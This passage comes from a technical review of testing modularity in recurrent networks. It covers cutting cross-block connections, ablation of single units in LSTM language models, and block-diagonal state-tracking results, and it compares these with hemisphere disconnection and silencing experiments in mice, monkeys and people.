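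This effect may appear late because the network doesn't need the group until the response, not because error slowly accumulates. Varying the delay could distinguish the two explanations. If the damage comes from drift, a longer delay should make it worse, but if the group only matters for responding, the damage should appear at the response whatever the delay.

Driscoll and colleagues also compared the fixed points of the intact and lesioned networks. A fixed point is a state the network would never leave if its input stayed the same. During the stimulus, the lesioned network still had a stable fixed point in nearly the same place as the intact network's, but during the response the fixed points differed markedly. This kind of comparison suits a cutting test because it describes where the network's state is heading without requiring a run of any particular length.

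It cannot fully replace a long run, because many of the fixed points are only approximate. Driscoll and colleagues accepted states for which the quantity

$$q = \tfrac12 \lVert h - F(h,u)\rVert^2$$

was between $10^{-15}$ and $10^{-3}$, where $F(h,u)$ is the state one step later under the constant input $u$. The distance moved in one step is $\sqrt{2q}$. At the loose end of the range this is about 0.045, so a state that kept moving in the same direction at that speed would travel 4.5 in 100 steps. At the strict end it would travel less than 0.00001. Two networks can therefore appear to have the same fixed points even though one of them forgets much faster. Their inputs also have to stay constant for long enough, which is true within each phase of these tasks but not of text or most other data.

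The grouping method also has limits. The number of groups depended on a threshold that Driscoll and colleagues call arbitrary, and they combined neighbouring groups for two of their six example lesions. In networks with tanh units, whose activity can be negative, similar groupings of tasks appeared but did not correspond to individual units. Partitioning these networks by unit would therefore miss their modularity, as it would in the motion-and-colour networks.

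### Single units in a language model

*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019) examined how a language model keeps track of whether a subject is singular or plural until it reaches the verb. Its ablations removed individual units rather than connections. The study identifies two units, 776 and 988, that carry the subject's grammatical number over long distances, and a "syntax" unit, 1150, whose activity rises between the subject and its verb and drops abruptly afterwards. The syntax unit showed the same pattern when other nouns and verbs came in between.

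The study proposes that syntax units control the gates of the number units, so that the number units store the subject's number until the verb. It also examines the weights from unit 1150 to the two number units, and those weights would be a natural target for a cut. Deleting unit 1150 itself removes its effect on every other unit and on the output, so a deletion can't show whether the connections to the number units were responsible for the resulting change.

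In such a test, the horizon is the distance between subject and verb. Suppose, as in the earlier gate example, that the cut lowers the share of its signal that a number unit keeps per word from 99% to 90%. After two words, the cut network still has 81% of the signal, which may be enough to choose the right verb form. After 15 words it has 21%, compared with 86% in the intact network. Testing on sentences with the verb close to the subject could therefore make an important connection look unnecessary.

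### The experiments side by side

The table covers the experiments that removed connections, groups of units or the signals they carry. Times in seconds are simulated time.

| Study | What the researchers removed | When | Horizon | Comparison or control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kononov and colleagues, isolated halves | All connections between the two populations, and the external input | After training | Until activity died out; no step counts in the text | One population against the other; no intact run | The output population held its activity much longer |
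| Kononov and colleagues, no feedback | Connections from output to input population | Throughout training | No step counts in the text | A separately trained network with feedback | The network integrated velocity but drifted |
| Torre and colleagues | Activity of the kick neurons, or their noise drive | After training, for the whole run | 60 steps | Intact run with the same start and noise; neurons outside the noise-accumulating populations | Switching stopped, but continued in the controls |
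| Zhou and colleagues | Connections from the prefrontal to the parietal module, by degrees | After training, during the second pattern | Within the second pattern's presentation | Different strengths of cut, in 41 networks | Significant effect on match information in 17 networks |
| Driscoll and colleagues | All outgoing weights of a group of units | After training, for the whole trial | One trial (1 to 4.6 seconds in the memory tasks) | Intact network; tasks that don't use the group | Damage mainly in tasks that use the group |

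## Evidence from networks trained without the connections

Training a network without certain connections, as Kononov and colleagues did with their ring network's feedback, tests whether the task requires those connections. Cutting connections after training instead tests whether a particular network uses them.

The answers can differ even for a simple task such as parity, where the network has to report whether it has seen an odd or even number of 1s so far. Take a made-up linear network whose two units start at (1, 0). An input of 0 leaves them alone, and an input of 1 swaps their values, so the first unit is 1 whenever the count is even. The recurrent matrix for an input of 1 is

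$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

If we treat each unit as a block and cut the links between them, both units' values drop to zero at the first 1 in the input, and the network can no longer track parity. This network therefore needs its links, but parity can also be solved without them, by a single unit that starts with the value 1 and changes sign at every 1 in the input.

If a cut network still gives the right answers, the task can be done without the connections, at least up to the length tested. Failing to train a network without the connections is weaker evidence that they are needed, because training can miss a solution that exists. For example, in *Improved State Mixing in Higher-order and Block Diagonal Linear Recurrent Networks*, Dubinin, Orvieto and Effenberger (2026) trained an LSTM to keep track of repeated shuffles of four objects. It scored 100% after training on 50,000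 examples but only 36.8% after training on 3,000.

An experimenter also can't plot a divergence curve for networks that were trained separately. Unit 5 in one network has no particular relation to unit 5 in another, so the experimenter can only compare the networks' outputs.

### Penalizing dependence between groups

A milder approach is to leave the connections available and penalize dependence during training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Disentangled Low-Rank RNN Framework for Uncovering Neural Connectivity and Dynamics*, did this with networks fitted to neural activity. In a low-rank network, the recurrent matrix is a product $W = AB$. $B$ compresses the activity of all the neurons into a few latent variables, and $A$ expands these back into a signal for each neuron. Li and colleagues sorted the latent variables into groups and added this penalty to the training loss:

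$$\beta\cdot \mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_g q(z_g)\Big)$$

Here $q(z)$ is the joint distribution of all latent variables, pooled over time steps, $q(z_g)$ is the distribution of group $g$ alone, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is zero only if the groups are statistically independent. Variables in the same group can depend on each other without penalty.

The penalty doesn't measure whether one group influences another. If one group takes a new random value at every step and a second group copies it one step later, their values at any given step are independent. The penalty is then zero, even though the second group depends entirely on the first. Li and colleagues also tried a version that penalizes the cross-block entries of $BA$, the matrix through which the latent variables act on one another. This is closer to removing connections but is valid only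 for linear networks.

On simulated recordings of 20 neurons, driven by two independent systems of three variables each, networks with and without the independence penalty all reached an $R^2$ of about 0.85 and recovered $W$ about equally well. They differed in how they divided $W$ into $A$ and $B$, and the penalized network's groups matched the two true systems best. For some of the other networks, sorting the latent variables into groups after training could match the true systems equally well, but finding the best grouping required knowing those systems. The number of possible groupings also grows quickly, from 10 for splitting six variables into two groups of three to 10,395 for splitting 12 variables into six pairs.

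Li and colleagues then fitted recordings of 154 neurons in a monkey's motor cortex during reaches in eight directions. With two groups of two variables, one group followed the hand's horizontal position and the other its vertical position, with an $R^2$ of about 0.8, compared with about 0.65 for two single variables. The match was much worse for axes rotated by 45 degrees, whereas networks without the penalty had no consistent preference for any axes. This suggests that the groups reflect something in the data rather than an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

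A network with 12 latent variables fit voltage images of a mouse's cortex equally well whether the variables formed one group or as many as twelve. But the groups did not become fully independent. With six pairs, the total correlation (a measure of dependence that is zero for independent variables) was 0.110 between pairs and 0.201 within them. During training, the model predicts each step from the recorded activity of the preceding steps, much as in the one-step test, so a good fit doesn't show whether the remaining dependence would matter in a long free run.

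### Blocks as a design choice

Other researchers build separate blocks into a network from the start, usually to save computation. *Efficient Sequence Learning with Group Recurrent Networks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2018) splits the input and the hidden state into $K$ groups. Each group receives only its own part of the input and its own previous state, so the recurrent layer needs only $1/K$ as many weights.

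Gao and colleagues expected completely separate groups to perform much worse, so they rearranged the units between layers and between time steps. With eight units in two groups, the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 becomes 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, 7, 4, 8. The first group then receives the values of units 1, 5, 2 and 6, and units 5 and 6 come from the second group. The weight matrix alone therefore shows two unconnected blocks, although half of each block's recurrent input comes from the other.

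In German–English translation, the ungrouped network scored 31.03 on BLEU, where higher is better. The grouped version scored 31.08 with two groups, 30.73 with eight and 30.35 with 16. The rearrangement lets the groups communicate, so these scores don't show that a network with independent blocks can translate.

*xLSTM* (2024) introduces a version of the LSTM whose memory cells are grouped into "heads", with recurrent connections within each head but not between heads. *xLSTM-Mixer* (2024) describes the input weights as acting across all the heads, with only the recurrent matrices being block-diagonal. Each head can therefore compute whatever it needs from the full input, even if another head already computes the same thing.

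Stacking layers lets heads pass information, but only forward. A second-layer head can receive the outputs of every first-layer head, but nothing returns to the first layer unless the network's outputs are fed back as inputs. The first-layer heads therefore remain independent of one another, and the whole network is block-triangular.

### State tracking on longer sequences

Researchers have compared block sizes most directly in linear recurrences whose matrix changes with the input:

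$$h_t = A(x_t)\,h_{t-1} + B x_t$$

Every unit is its own block if $A(x_t)$ is diagonal, and all the units form one block if it is dense. The usual tests are state-tracking tasks, in which each input updates a state and the network has to output the result. Examples include parity and permutation composition, where each input shuffles a few objects and the network outputs their current order.

Diagonal networks have trouble tracking shuffles because the result depends on the order of the swaps. Starting from *abc*, swapping the first two objects and then the last two gives *bca*, but the opposite order gives *cab*. A diagonal network multiplies each stored value by one factor per input, and the product is the same in either order. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) notes that a change of coordinates can make a set of matrices all diagonal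 only if the order of multiplying them doesn't matter, so changing coordinates can't remove the difficulty.

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) proves that a diagonal network of this kind, with limited numerical precision and a fixed number of layers, can't track shuffles of five objects over arbitrarily long sequences. The proof relies on a standard but unproven assumption in complexity theory. In experiments, one layer was enough for an ordinary nonlinear recurrent network and for a dense linear one, while the diagonal model Mamba needed more layers as the sequences got longer.

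*Structured Linear CDEs* (Walker, Yang and colleagues, 2025) repeated this test for sequences of 3 to 20 shuffles. A dense linear network and one with blocks of four each needed only one layer to exceed 90% accuracy at every length. Diagonal networks again needed more layers for longer sequences. Both works trained a separate model for each length, so these results show what a network can learn at a given length, but not whether it would still work on longer sequences.

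#### Trained at length 40, tested at 500

Fan, Chi and Rudnicky (2023), in *Advancing Regular Language Reasoning in Linear Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested networks well beyond their training length. Their own network had eight blocks of eight units. They compared it with S4 and S4D, which use the same matrix at every step, and Liquid-S4, which lets the input change only part of the matrix. All the models were nearly perfect at the training length of about 40. At about 500 steps, their accuracies were:

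| Task | Blocks of eight | S4 | S4D (diagonal) | Liquid-S4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of digits, modulo 5 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Whether the first and last digits match | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Arithmetic, modulo 5 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.20 on the first and third tasks, so the other models performed close to chance on them. The scores are somewhat optimistic because Fan and colleagues report each model's best test accuracy during training.

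The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of block size, because the blocks of eight depended fully on the input and the other models' matrices did not. Walker and colleagues provide a better comparison. They trained two-layer networks on sequences of 3 to 40 steps and tested them on sequences of 40 to 256. In the block-diagonal networks, they fixed the number of non-zero weights per matrix at 512, so larger blocks meant fewer units. The accuracies, in percent, are averages over the test lengths and five runs:

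| Block size | Units | Position on a ring of five | Arithmetic, modulo 5 | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (diagonal) | 128 or 512 | 73.4 | 20.8 | 91.9 |
| 2 | 256 | 99.2 | 41.1 | 93.4 |
| 4 | 128 | 100.0 | 45.6 | 88.4 |
| 8 | 64 | 93.9 | 63.9 | 59.9 |
| 16 | 32 | 97.8 | 57.8 | 50.7 |
| Guessing | | 20.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |

Larger blocks generally helped with arithmetic but hurt parity, where blocks of 16 did no better than guessing. A network with blocks of 16 could still solve parity with a single sign-changing unit, because a diagonal matrix is a special case of a block-diagonal one, but training didn't find that solution. Mamba scored 54.5% on parity, probably for a different reason: its factors are always positive, so no unit can change sign.

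The results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 32 points for blocks of 16 on arithmetic. A network with one block of 16 and 256 single units did best on that task, at 94.5%. The comparison did not include a fully dense linear network, but an ordinary LSTM, which is dense and nonlinear, scored 99.9% or more on every task.

#### How large the blocks have to be

In Dubinin and colleagues' experiments, the required block size grew with the number of objects. For three objects, single units reached 56.3% and blocks of two reached 100%. For five objects, the accuracies were:

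| Block size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 21.5% | 33.8% | 48.4% | 88.2% | 100% |

These figures don't separate sequence lengths, so they can't show whether the smaller blocks fail immediately or only later. Block size alone was also not sufficient. Dubinin and colleagues tested another kind of block of size five, in which each unit combines only its own last five values, and it reached 37.7%.

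Language modelling was much less sensitive to block size. In models with about 210 million parameters, perplexity was 20.7 with single units, 19.8 with blocks of two and 20.5 with blocks of eight. Dubinin and colleagues argue that predicting web text depends mostly on retrieving earlier material, and that few words require the network to track a hidden state.

No task of this general kind needs links between blocks if the blocks are large enough. Walker and colleagues prove that block-diagonal networks can approximate any continuous function of an input path (over a suitably limited set of paths) as closely as desired, provided the largest block keeps growing as the network does. In their construction, the block size grows only with the logarithm of the number of units. Because the need for links depends on block size, a result for blocks of four is weak evidence about a partition into two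 halves of 400 units.

### From separate training to cutting

None of these experiments cut the connections in a network that had been trained with them. Success with separate blocks doesn't predict that such a network would still work after the cut, because ordinary training doesn't favor solutions that work without the connections. For example, the two-unit parity network fails at the first 1 once its connections are cut, even though diagonal networks trained from the start can do well on parity.

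A proof that separate blocks can't do a task also applies to a network cut after training, because the proof covers every possible setting of the weights. Suppose a dense linear network with a fixed number of layers tracks shuffles of five objects perfectly at every length. If we set all the weights between its units to zero, the network becomes diagonal, and under the same complexity assumption it must fail on some sequences. The proof doesn't give the length at which this happens. A low score from a network trained with separate blocks doesn't show that a cut network will fail. Blocks of 16 scored 50.7% on parity, but a network cut after training could still score 100% if the cut left one sign-changing unit intact.

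When a network fails after the connections between its blocks are cut, training a second network with the same blocks but no connections between them can help explain why. If the second network succeeds at the same sequence lengths, the task can be solved without the connections, and the first network depends on them because of the solution it happened to learn. An interpreter could then explain the second network block by block, but that explanation might not apply to the first.

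## Evidence from disconnecting and silencing areas in animal brains

Neuroscientists have run disconnection experiments on recurrent circuits in living animals. An animal receives an instruction, waits a second or more, and then acts on it. During this delay, groups of neurons stay active and preserve the memory of the instruction far longer than a single neuron could, since one neuron can hold a signal only for milliseconds. Researchers can silence one area with light, or cut the fibres between two areas, and follow the activity until the animal responds. The delay corresponds to the horizon of the cutting test.

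The brain's two hemispheres are an obvious pair of blocks. *Cognitive independence and interactions between cerebral hemispheres* (Brincat and Miller, 2025) reviews evidence that they can often operate independently but that their interactions are critical for cognition. Silencing one area immediately affects the other much as zeroing the connections from the silenced area would, but it also removes the signals that the silenced area sends everywhere else.

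### A cut that does harm only after a disturbance

Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, studied mice that had to remember which way to move. They switched off the premotor cortex in one hemisphere for part of the delay, then let it resume. According to *Learning How the Brain Recovers from Disruptions* (2016), an account of the study by Janelia/HHMI, where it took place, existing models predicted that activity would pick up where it had stopped and remain behind schedule. Instead, it caught up with where it would have been without the interruption, and the mice completed the task. When the researchers silenced both hemispheres, both recovery and performance were poor.

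Li and colleagues then cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the hemispheres, and found that each hemisphere could still maintain its activity by itself. But when they silenced one side after the cut, that side did not recover, even though the other was undisturbed. If they had only cut the connection and recorded the activity, they would not have found that the connection helps a silenced side recover.

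A made-up network with one unit per hemisphere behaves the same way:

$$a_{t+1} = \tanh(2a_t + 0.05\,b_t), \qquad b_{t+1} = \tanh(2b_t + 0.05\,a_t)$$

Positive values mean "move right" and negative values mean "move left". After an instruction to move right, both units settle at 0.962. If we cut the links, they settle at 0.958, so the gap between each unit's values with and without the links stays below 0.005 however long the run lasts.

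Suppose a disturbance sets $a$ to zero for one step. In the intact network, the small input from $b$ starts $a$ moving in the right direction, and $a$ reaches 0.14 after two steps, 0.60 after four and 0.94 after six. In the cut network, $a$ stays at zero unless noise pushes it towards one of the two answers at random.

If such disturbances hit each unit independently with probability 0.001 per step, the intact network loses its memory only when both units are hit at the same step. The chance of that within 1,000 steps is about 0.1%. In the cut network, each unit has a 63% chance of being hit by then, and there is a 40% chance that both have been hit.

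The cutting test should therefore include runs with disturbances. The experimenter can reset part of one block at the same step in the intact and cut networks, or add the same noise to both throughout, and then measure recovery by comparing each disturbed run with an undisturbed run of the same network. If the intact network returns to its undisturbed path and the cut one doesn't, the cross-block weights correct errors, even if they contribute almost nothing in an undisturbed run.

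Recovery after silencing can be explained without a second copy of the memory. *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* describes a model in which a loop between the cortex and the thalamus removes errors in preparatory activity that would affect the coming movement. This model also predicts selective recovery after silencing, in line with the mouse data. The experiment with the cut corpus callosum points to the other hemisphere, because a loop within one hemisphere should have survived the cut.

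### A link whose effect depends on the state

In *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks* (2021), Chen, Kang and colleagues recorded from both hemispheres of mice at once, with an average of 71 neurons on each side. The mice felt a pole with their whiskers, waited 1.7 seconds, and licked left or right depending on where the pole had been. Across 135 sessions with 39 mice, the researchers silenced one hemisphere and measured selectivity in the other, which is the difference in firing rate between "left" and "right" trials. They defined a hemisphere's modularity as the fraction of its selectivity that remained while the other side was silent.

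Modularity varied along a continuum, mostly between mice rather than between sessions with the same mouse. In some mice, each hemisphere stayed selective when the other was silenced. In others, silencing the left hemisphere abolished selectivity in the right, but silencing the right hardly affected the left. A result from one mouse may not hold for another, as with the 41 networks that Zhou and colleagues trained.

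The direction of the dependence varied with the side of the pole during training, so anatomy alone did not fix it. The pole touched the right whiskers, which send their signals mainly to the left hemisphere. When Chen and colleagues trained other mice with the pole on the left, the right hemisphere drove the left one instead. They reproduced this in recurrent networks with two modules, where the module with the stronger input drove the other. A one-way dependence may therefore reflect the training inputs rather than a lasting division of labour.

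After silencing ended, selectivity recovered on average to 2.24 spikes per second, compared with 2.87 in undisturbed trials. The mice chose correctly in 77.3% of trials with silencing and 83.9% of undisturbed trials. Recovery was best when the undisturbed hemisphere had high modularity. This makes sense, because a hemisphere that loses its own memory when the other is silenced cannot restore the other's. Both hemispheres carried the choice in normal trials, so duplicate information was not enough to protect it.

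There is an apparent conflict here. A hemisphere has to ignore its partner to survive the partner's silencing, but it has to listen to its partner to recover from its own. To see how both could be true, Chen and colleagues fitted a simple model to undisturbed trials:

$$X^A_{t+1} = \alpha X^A_t + \beta(z_t)\,X^B_t$$

Here $X$ is the strength of the choice signal in each hemisphere. The coefficient $\beta$ takes one value when A's signal is strong and another when it is weak. The fit allowed the two values to be equal, but B's influence was consistently smaller when A's signal was strong. Inputs shared by both hemispheres could produce some of this pattern, since the model only predicts one recording from another. However, the influence estimated from undisturbed trials also predicted how well the hemispheres recovered from silencing. In a direct test, silencing one side late in the delay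 did more damage when the other side's signal was weak, though this evidence was weaker (p < 0.05 on a one-tailed test).

This effect can occur without a separate gate. In the two-unit example, the link delivers about 0.048 to unit $a$ in every state. This input raises $a$'s next value by 0.048 when $a$ is at zero, but by only 0.004 when $a$ is at 0.958, where tanh is nearly flat. An experimenter who starts every run from a settled state will therefore get a small gap after the cut. The link has more chance to affect the result if some runs start while the memory is still forming, or from states that noise has weakened.

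Chen and colleagues found the same dependence on state in 30 of their recurrent networks by calculating how a small change in one module affected the other. The networks withstood silencing even though training hadn't included it, but only when the weights between modules started out smaller than those within them, training changed only the weights within modules, and the units were nonlinear. Without these conditions, some networks learned stable memories but had no modular organization and did not withstand silencing. Ordinary training changes all the weights, so these results are no reason to expect independent blocks in a network that wasn't designed to have them.

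### Shared errors and private errors

Weak links can coordinate two memories without merging them. *Redundant prefrontal hemispheres adapt storage strategy to working memory demands* (Tschiersch, Umakantha and colleagues, 2026) analysed recordings from both prefrontal hemispheres of three monkeys. The monkeys saw a dot, remembered its position for 1.5 to 3 seconds, and then looked at where it had been.

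Tschiersch and colleagues estimated the remembered position from the activity of separate groups of neurons and tested whether the errors were correlated. The errors should be equally correlated within and across hemispheres if the hemispheres form a single network, and uncorrelated across hemispheres if they are unconnected. The average correlation was 0.05 between groups in the same hemisphere and 0.01 between groups in opposite hemispheres. Both values differed clearly from zero but were low, presumably because estimates from a few dozen recorded sites are noisy. The hemispheres thus seem to accumulate mostly separate errors, with a small shared part.

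As far as the data can show, a second kind of drift was confined to one hemisphere. Before a new trial, activity related to the previous position sometimes reappeared in one hemisphere. During the next delay, that hemisphere's memory shifted towards that position by 1.86° on average, while the opposite hemisphere's memory shifted by 0.05°, which was not distinguishable from zero. This analysis covered the two monkeys whose answers leaned towards the previous position.

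Nobody cut connections or silenced brain areas in these monkeys, so a common input could also explain the shared errors. Removing the effect of small eye movements, the most plausible common source, left the pattern intact. The analysis used only 18,184 of the 64,504 trials, and all the selected trials were rewarded and had errors of at most 22.5°, so it describes small drift in successful trials and can't show whether the hemispheres fail together.

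The study's simulations come closer to a cutting test. Each hemisphere was a network of spiking neurons that stored a position as a bump of activity on a ring. The strength of the links between the two networks ranged from zero to 1% of the strength of the connections within each, and 0.2% fitted the private drift best. Links between neurons that represented the same position produced shared errors, but random links did not, even at 1%. The total strength of the cross-block weights was therefore again a poor predictor of their effect.

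Removing the links made each simulated hemisphere less precise but hardly changed the precision of their averaged answer. For example, if one hemisphere is off by +3° and the other by −1°, a link that pulls both towards +1° reduces the larger error but leaves the average at +1°. Cutting the links therefore changes the hemispheres' states much more than it changes their combined output.

#### More items to remember

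How much the two hemispheres duplicate each other also depends on how much they have to store. In one set of simulations, each hemisphere's network could hold only one item, and each item sent a stronger signal to the hemisphere opposite its side of the visual field. When there was one item on each side, the two networks stored different items. When both items were on the same side, the networks sometimes stored the same one, so the pair stored only 1.75 items on average.

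Storing the same item in both networks improved precision, however. The standard deviation of the answers was 3.91°, compared with 5.37° when each network held its own item. Averaging two independent errors would reduce 5.37° to 3.80°, so the errors of the weakly linked networks were almost independent.

A version of the model with more capacity held two items largely in duplicate but divided four items between the hemispheres. Competition between the items caused this change, while the model's links stayed the same. Tschiersch and colleagues tested this prediction on the behaviour of 18 people, not on the monkeys' recordings. With two items, people's memory of one shifted towards the other about equally whether the two were in the same half of the visual field or in opposite halves. With four items, the shift towards items in the opposite half almost vanished. This fits the model, but behaviour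 alone can't show where the brain stored the items.

The amount to remember is therefore another setting to vary in a cutting or silencing test. Silencing one block may do little harm when the other holds a copy of the same information, but much more when the task uses the full capacity of both.

### Damage that fades and damage that lasts

Two areas can also hold a memory jointly, so that silencing either one degrades the other's part of it. *Cortical feedback loops bind distributed representations of working memory* (Voitov and Mrsic-Flogel, 2022) reports such a case in mice. The mice saw a striped pattern, waited 0.8 to 4 seconds, and then had to compare the next pattern with the first. At the start of the delay, the researchers silenced either a visual area called AM or a premotor area called M2 for 0.6 seconds, including a gradual release.

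While silencing one area, they recorded the signals it received from the other. Silencing either area reduced the information that the other area's signals carried about the first pattern. The average strength of these signals didn't change significantly, so measuring overall activity would not have revealed this loss.

A raw distance between states could also miss it. Voitov and Mrsic-Flogel removed the 100 patterns of activity that varied most, which made up about 95% of the variance. In 68% of trials, they could still tell from the remaining activity which of two patterns the mouse had seen, compared with 50% by guessing.

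The damage lasted for different lengths of time:

| Silenced area | Memory signal from the other area, first 1.6 s | After 1.6 s | Errors after delays under 1.6 s | Errors after longer delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2 | Weakened | Recovered | More | No significant change |
| AM | Weakened | Still weakened | More | More |

Testing M2 only with short delays would have led to an overestimate of its lasting importance. Longer delays make the task harder, which could hide an effect of silencing, but silencing AM still raised errors after long delays. The recovery of the memory signal also supports a real difference between the areas. The paper gives different p-values for the errors in its text and in a figure caption, but the pattern is the same in both.

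These experiments silenced an area briefly, whereas the cutting test removes connections permanently. Once silencing ends, $\delta$ in the earlier formula for the gap drops to zero, so the damage lasts only if errors from the silencing period persist.

The effect of a permanent cut can also fade if the missing signal mattered only early on. Suppose a unit in A keeps 0.9 of its value per step, and B sends it 0.05 per step only during the first ten steps. If the connection is cut from the start, the gap between the cut and intact runs reaches 0.33 at step 10 but falls to 0.005 by step 50. So short runs can exaggerate the damage as well as hide it.

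### Where animal experiments fall short of the test

Surgeons can't always cut every fibre of the corpus callosum, and the few that remain may be enough to keep the hemispheres integrated. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No Disconnection Syndrome after Near-Complete Callosotomy*, compared three people whose corpus callosum had been completely cut with one whose cut was nearly complete. A complete cut breaks down the integration between the hemispheres, but the person with the nearly complete cut did not have this disconnection syndrome. So the share of connections removed is a poor guide to the share of communication lost. In a simulated network, the experimenter can check that every cross-block weight is exactly zero.

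Brain areas also influence each other indirectly, through other areas. Voitov and Mrsic-Flogel note that the effects they measured may have travelled through direct connections between AM and M2 or through regions below the cortex. Silencing an area interrupts all the routes that start there, whereas cutting the direct fibres leaves the indirect routes open. Similar indirect routes survive in a network with several layers.

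Lasting damage is also harder to interpret because brains adapt to it. *Rapid and Bihemispheric Reorganization of Neuronal Activity in Premotor Cortex* cites extensive evidence that a lesion leads to reorganization in both hemispheres. An animal tested some time after surgery is therefore closer to a cut network that has had further training than to one with frozen weights. Silencing an area for less than a second leaves little time for reorganization, so it matches the frozen network better in that respect, but it can't show the effect of a permanent cut.

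The main limitation of these experiments is that researchers can't repeat a trial in an intact brain with the same starting state, inputs and noise, so they have to compare averages over many trials. If silencing raises a stored value by 0.3 in half of the trials and lowers it by 0.3 in the other half, the average doesn't change, but paired runs of a simulated network would show a gap of 0.3 every time.
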